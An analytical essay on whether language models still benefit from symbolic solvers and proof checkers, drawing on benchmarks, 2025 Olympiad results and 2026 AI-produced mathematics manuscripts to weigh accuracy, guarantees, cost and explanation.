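If a network could do all the reasoning itself, nobody would have to check that it and a separate symbolic program use "pedestrian" in the same sense. Researchers have long disputed whether networks can do this. *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) recounts a 2019 debate in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it unrealistic to expect a single uniform network to handle abstraction and reasoning. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, replied that step-by-step reasoning was possible within deep learning. The performance of language models at the time supported Marcus's view. In one of his examples, which the paper repeats, GPT-3 was given the problem of getting a wide table through a doorway and suggested sawing the door in half. By late 2026,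 though, language models were proving conjectures that had been open for decades.

A symbolic module could still be worth having if it makes answers more accurate, guarantees them, saves data and energy, or makes answers easier to explain. The evidence supports some of these reasons more than others.

### The case for leaving the reasoning to the network

The computer scientist Rich Sutton made the general argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He described the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built what they knew about the task into their systems, which helped at first, but more general methods that could use more computation later overtook those systems. On this view, a designer who writes transitivity into a network is making the same mistake.

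Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is a weaker argument against symbolic modules than it may seem. He names two methods that keep improving with more computation, learning and search, and a solver is a search program. Deep Blue, which he cites as a success in chess, had no neural network. He warns against hand-written knowledge of a domain, such as a rule about when a car must stop. That warning hardly applies to the kernel of the Lean proof assistant, which contains only general rules of logic.

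Stronger evidence comes from models that learn to reason in steps. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how reinforcement learning could produce such reasoning without examples of it. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, tried each training problem several times, a program checked the final answers, and training made the more successful attempts more likely. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

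In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, earning 35 of 42 points and a gold-medal score. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and three former medallists graded them, according to the news site The Decoder. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck as saying the model had "no tools no nothing". Its developers told Scientific American that they had used reinforcement learning and let the model think for hours instead of minutes. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think achieved the same score, also in ordinary language. A year earlier, the company had needed AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry to score 28. The 2025 results show that a gold medal no longer required a symbolic program, but they are not a controlled test of removing it, because the networks had also improved.

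On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had attempted, a success rate of about 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which are often easier to find by brute search than general proofs. OpenAI said that most results came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). If so, most of these results did not need an elaborate program around the model to divide up the work.

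### Symbols as a means of communication

In *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, Silver and Mitchell (2023) offer a theoretical reason to expect this. They argue that symbols are mainly tools for communication and that the thinking itself happens in distributed patterns of neural activity. People use words to pass on knowledge that would be slow or dangerous to acquire by experience. They also use words to guide and justify their own thinking, and having words for things biases what they learn next.

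Part of their evidence comes from brain scans, in which "house" and the Portuguese "casa" produce nearly the same pattern of activity, so most of the pattern seems to represent the concept rather than the word. Timing studies also separate the word from the concept. The length of a written word is detectable in brain activity after about 100 to 150 milliseconds and has disappeared by 300, while the meaning builds up gradually from about 150 to 450 milliseconds.

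If this is right, a network may not need symbols as the basic units of its reasoning, but a separate symbolic program could still be useful. People think with neurons and still use calculators, because a calculator makes fewer mistakes with long sums. Silver and Mitchell's view is equally consistent with a language model that writes out its steps and one that writes a formal statement for a solver.

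Hybrid systems such as DeepProbLog train a network to supply neural predicates. In 2025, Adam Stein and colleagues argued in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should Be Paved with Foundation Models* that prompting a large pretrained model can replace this specialised training, though they would keep the symbolic program. In digit addition, one would show the model each image, ask which digit it contains and pass the answers to an ordinary program that adds them. No gradient has to pass through the program, and the model cannot pick up a reasoning shortcut from the sums, because it doesn't learn from them. The model can still misread an image, and it can invent irrelevant symbols when it has to choose them itself.

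### Symbolic programs behind the network's success

Marra and colleagues note that describing networks as succeeding alone leaves out the search, checking and training signals that symbolic tools already provide. DeepSeek's training signals came from such tools. A program with fixed rules compared each mathematical answer with the correct one, and a compiler and test cases checked the code. The model learned to reason from this feedback, although it reasons without these programs once trained.

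It is unclear how far this applies to the October manuscripts. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the architecture, the training, or whether the model wrote its proofs in one go or went back and forth with Lean. He wrote that the result could be a step towards general intelligence, or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data that does not carry over to other fields.

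OpenAI's earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), gives a clearer order of events. A model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. On this account, Lean confirmed proofs that the model had already found. The results also did not depend entirely on one company's methods. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge said that a public Claude model had reproduced about half of them within a day from a generic prompt, without internet access.

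A model can now do research mathematics without help from a symbolic program while it works on a problem. The published results do not settle whether it could have learned to do this without symbolic checkers during training.

### One model, with and without a solver

Comparing different systems cannot isolate what a solver contributes. For that, the same model has to attempt the same problems with and without one.

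In 2023, symbolic solvers usually helped language models reason more accurately. Theo Olausson and colleagues built LINC, in which a language model translates a problem into first-order logic and a theorem prover decides whether the conclusion follows. On ProofWriter, a collection of short lists of facts and rules in simple English, GPT-4 scored 26 percentage points higher with LINC than with step-by-step reasoning. StarCoder+, a much smaller model, scored 10 points higher with LINC than GPT-4 did with step-by-step reasoning. On FOLIO, whose problems use more natural English, GPT-4 scored about the same with both methods.

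Translation tended to lose information. For instance, when a problem relied on unstated common knowledge, the prover could not reach the conclusion. Step-by-step reasoning more often produced a false inference or missed a long chain of inferences.

*Logic-LM*, from the same year, chose a different solver for each kind of problem. These are its percentages of correct answers with GPT-4:

| Test | What the model has to do | Steps in words | With a solver |
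|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | Follow chains of rules about invented categories | 99 | 83 |
| ProofWriter | Decide whether a statement follows from facts and rules | 68 | 80 |
| FOLIO | The same, with more natural language | 71 | 79 |
| LogicalDeduction | Put objects in order from clues | 75 | 88 |
| AR-LSAT | Solve puzzles from a law school admission test | 35 | 43 |

The solver raised scores by 8 to 13 points on four of the tests. On PrOntoQA, where GPT-4 was already almost perfect when reasoning in words, it lowered the score by 16 points.

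Later models are in that position on many more problems. The stronger model in Sarkar's test, for example, solved 76 of 77 problems in words but at most 69 with a solver. All its failures with the solver were on duty scheduling. For this model, writing the constraints correctly was harder than solving the problem. The test is small and most of its puzzles were easy for the model, so it provides little evidence about problems with thousands of constraints.

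Calculation tools remained useful for longer. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it tested both on the 2025 AIME with and without a Python interpreter. Python raised o3's score from 88.9% to 98.4% and o4-mini's from 92.7% to 99.5%. These gains amount to two or three more correct answers out of 30, and the test left almost no room for larger ones.

There is less evidence for research mathematics. The agent that solved nine of Erdős's open problems attempted 353, and it also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, according to *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026). But this agent and the simpler one in the same study both used Lean, as did EUREKA. Their success rates cannot be compared with the 9% for OpenAI's model in October, because the models and the problems were different.

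### Why better models can make a solver less useful

A simple calculation explains the reversal between 2023 and 2026. Suppose a model that reasons in words gets each step right with probability s, independently of the others, and a problem needs k steps. The model solves the problem with probability sᵏ. With a solver, the model only has to translate the problem, which it does correctly with probability t, whatever the number of steps. The solver helps when t is greater than sᵏ. The table shows how many steps a problem must have before the solver helps.

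| Chance that a step is right | If 90% of translations are right | If 99% of translations are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 11 steps | 2 steps |
| 99.9% | 106 steps | 11 steps |
| 99.99% | 1,054 steps | 101 steps |

More reliable reasoning raises the problem length at which a solver becomes the better choice, and more reliable translation lowers it. The calculation favours the solver by assuming that it always finishes, which it may not do on hard problems, and by ignoring that reasoning models often notice and correct their own mistakes. Long problems also often take more effort to translate, and errors in verbal reasoning are not always independent. Still, as long as each step carries some risk of an uncorrected error, an exact procedure is better beyond a certain length, provided that the model can describe the problem to it.

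### Longer and altered problems

d'Avila Garcez wrote in December 2025 that step-by-step prompting will solve a reasoning task one day and fail at a very similar one the next. He cites *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), in which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues took school-level word problems and changed the names, the numbers or the amount of irrelevant detail. In one of them, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Several models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such additions lowered accuracy by up to 65%, although the drop was under 20% for o1-preview, an early model that used reinforcement learning to reason in steps.

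*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested models on longer problems. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using three pegs and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks take 7 moves and 10 disks take 1,023. The models did well on small stacks but failed completely above a certain size, even when the prompt contained the procedure for solving the puzzle.

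Alex Lawsen replied that part of this failure came from the test. Writing out every move for a tall stack could exceed the answer's length limit, and some versions of a separate river-crossing puzzle had no solution. When he instead asked for a short program that prints the moves, models did well on stacks they had failed on before.

The reply supports a symbolic module more than it might appear to. d'Avila Garcez uses the same puzzle to explain what he wants from extraction, which is a recursive description that works for towers of any height. The models Lawsen tested wrote such a description themselves, so nobody had to extract it from their weights. But running it through a million moves without errors still takes an ordinary computer.

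Larger logic puzzles were also harder. *SATBench* (2025) turns logical formulas into stories and asks models whether all the conditions can be true together. On the hard puzzles with no solution, o4-mini was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Proving that there is no solution requires ruling out every possibility, which a symbolic solver does exactly and, at these sizes, quickly.

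Marra and colleagues cite two encouraging results for hybrid systems. Neural Logic Machines, from 2019, learned sorting and graph problems on small examples and solved larger ones. A 2023 method that trains a network and a symbolic component jointly generalised better than ordinary networks from short to long additions and from fewer to more disks in the Tower of Hanoi. These were small networks on tidy tasks, and Marra and colleagues present better generalisation as a hypothesis to test.

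All the failures above come from models of 2024 and 2025, and there is good reason not to assume that later models share them. Hamilton and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a language model could not use analogy or logic to give answers missing from its training data. The October manuscripts refute that, because they solve problems nobody had solved before. But solving a new problem takes a different skill from answering fifty rewordings of an old one consistently, so a model that solves 9% of open problems can be highly creative and still be inconsistent. Repeating the kiwi and Hanoi tests on the models of late 2026 would provide better evidence about their consistency than another theorem would.

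### Guarantees

High accuracy is not enough to guarantee that a proof is correct. If a model's proofs were right 99% of the time, about seven of 722 manuscripts would be wrong, and readers would not know which ones. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A language model that rereads its own proof does not check it this way.

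In February 2026, OpenAI attempted ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. In *First Proof submissions* (2026), it judged at least five of its proofs likely to be correct. It had at first believed its answer to another problem was correct, but changed its mind after experts discussed it.

About 45% of the papers in the October release came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Because of a sign error, OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code. This is weak evidence that formalisation prevented such errors. If three unrelated errors hit papers at random, the chance that none hit a paper with Lean code would be about 17% (0.55³). If the three papers shared a single error, the chance would be closer to 55%.

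Lean code also does not always cover the paper's results. According to the Xena post, 290 theorems have code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said otherwise. Before relying on such code, a reader has to compare the formal statement with the paper's and compile the files. For many of the papers, according to the post, nobody had yet done all the necessary tests, though there was no reason to expect failures.

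Comparing the statements can be a lot of work. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Its final statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate of them. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a misstated theorem this complex would probably be false. Lean has also had a bug that could have let it accept a false proof, so even the kernel's guarantee depends on its code being correct.

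A formal proof is still more reliable than an unchecked one, but this evidence suggests that the checker need not be a module of the AI system. A model can find a proof in words, and anyone can later use another program to formalise and check it. In *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, the Italian company noze says that people can check OpenAI's proof on the equations of fluid flow without trusting whoever produced it.

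A system that has to act at once, such as a car's controller, cannot wait for someone to verify its decisions later, so the shield that blocks forbidden actions has to run alongside the network. Marra and colleagues also mention protein design, where a useful protein may have to satisfy several exact conditions on its charge and the number of each amino acid. Networks that only sample likely sequences have trouble meeting all the conditions reliably, which is a reason to add a solver. Many decisions, however, have no exact condition to enforce. Marcus gives cancer research and military strategy as examples of fields without the right-or-wrong feedback of mathematics, and a proof checker is of little use there either.

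### Data and energy

d'Avila Garcez's economic argument is that larger networks need enormous amounts of data and energy, whereas a system that reuses extracted knowledge should need less of both over time. Marra and colleagues similarly suggest that rules can reduce what a network has to learn, so a smaller one could do the job. They call this a research hypothesis. KBANN's DNA experiments and the digit sums support it for small networks whose designers knew the right rules. The report on each of the big mathematical results gives the cost of finding answers and not of training the model, so they cannot test it at the other end of the scale.

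Finding the answers has become fairly cheap. According to OpenAI, the tokens for its ten August solutions cost about $2,000 in total. For October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. That excludes the cost of the other nine-tenths of the problems, which the model failed to solve. The agent that searched for formal proofs of Erdős's problems cost a few hundred dollars per problem. These costs are of the same order of magnitude, so neither reasoning in words nor reasoning with Lean is clearly cheaper.

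The fluid-flow proof took far more computation. According to noze, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, and formalising the proof took another 17. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) compares those 17 hours with human labour. An old rule of thumb allows 40 hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of a research paper takes 20 times as long, 166 pages would take 166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 person-hours. The post concludes that the hours needed fell by four orders of magnitude.

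But this compares hours of labour with elapsed hours. If all 10,000 agents worked on the formalisation throughout, they spent 170,000 agent-hours on it, slightly more than the estimate for people. The 17 hours therefore don't measure the saving, which may still be large because an agent-hour is probably much cheaper than an hour of an expert's time.

Formal checking also takes computing resources. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. The Xena post reports that an attempt to compile it on the writer's own computer ran out of memory, and that he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. That is a lot for one theorem, though tiny compared with the computation used to train a large model.

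The efficiency argument for a symbolic module is strongest for routine work. A calculator adds two long numbers using almost no energy, while a language model that works through the digits in words does many thousands of times as much arithmetic and gives a less reliable answer. Marra and colleagues similarly criticize people who use large models for tasks that simpler tools could handle.

### Explanation

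Most of the October manuscripts were hard to read even for experts, according to a post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician on the social network Mathstodon. This was despite their being proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which should be the easiest kind to learn from. One reader asked Claude for a clearer version of a paper and got one, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in the writing. OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases.

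Readers also learned little about how the model found its ideas. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the results came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, and they object to calling such summaries "reasoning traces". A summary that a model writes afterwards may leave out what led to the idea.

Formalising the proofs would not fix this. Lean code makes every inference explicit, which helps someone who doubts a particular step, but a reader would not learn why Fermat's Last Theorem is true from 13 million lines of it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in the 372 results could use them in all sorts of new ways, and gives this as a reason to keep human understanding central. A well-written page is more useful for that understanding than a formal proof.

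Symbolic modules are more useful for explaining decisions in systems that apply fixed rules. If a bank has to tell an applicant which condition she failed, it can find the exact condition in a rule base, whereas a language model's account of its own decision may be plausible but inaccurate. The rules still explain only the steps after the network supplies the facts.

### Has scaling failed?

In his December 2025 article, d'Avila Garcez wrote that it was fair to say that the "scale is all you need" approach "has failed". His reasons were that language models still made things up three years after ChatGPT appeared, that correcting them case by case was too expensive, and that scaling had not produced artificial general intelligence. By artificial general intelligence he meant the ability to adapt to novelty from few examples, to be creative, to reason abstractly and to recognise the most beautiful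 of several correct derivations.

The statement's claim about mathematical reasoning looked wrong within a year. One model solved or partly solved 372 problems that had resisted specialists for decades. Such problems are a severe test of novelty, and it is hard to deny that solving them took abstract reasoning and, in at least some cases, creativity. The complaint about beauty is more defensible, given what experts thought of the writing.

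His point about reliability is only partly out of date. OpenAI mistook a wrong proof for a right one in February 2026 and withdrew three papers in October. Leech and colleagues add that 14 other papers needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. A system that makes errors at that rate can still reason very capably, but he calls for systems that "never hallucinate".

The scaling slogan that d'Avila Garcez attacks is about making networks and their training data larger, but the successes of 2025 and 2026 also depended on reinforcement learning and long thinking times. He describes extra computation at answer time as a step towards neurosymbolic AI, on the grounds that reasoning in a computer is essentially search. On that reading, the Olympiad and October results are partly a success for neurosymbolic AI, even though the models may have written only English. But if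 thinking for longer counts as neurosymbolic, almost any advance in reasoning would confirm his view, and the claim that scaling failed would be nearly impossible to refute.

His claim is easier to test if it is about explicit symbolic programs. To test it, researchers would have to train one model with answer checkers, compilers and Lean, and another with the same amount of computation but only human or neural judges. If the second model fell far behind, symbolic programs would be necessary for producing capable reasoners, including reasoners that later work without such programs.
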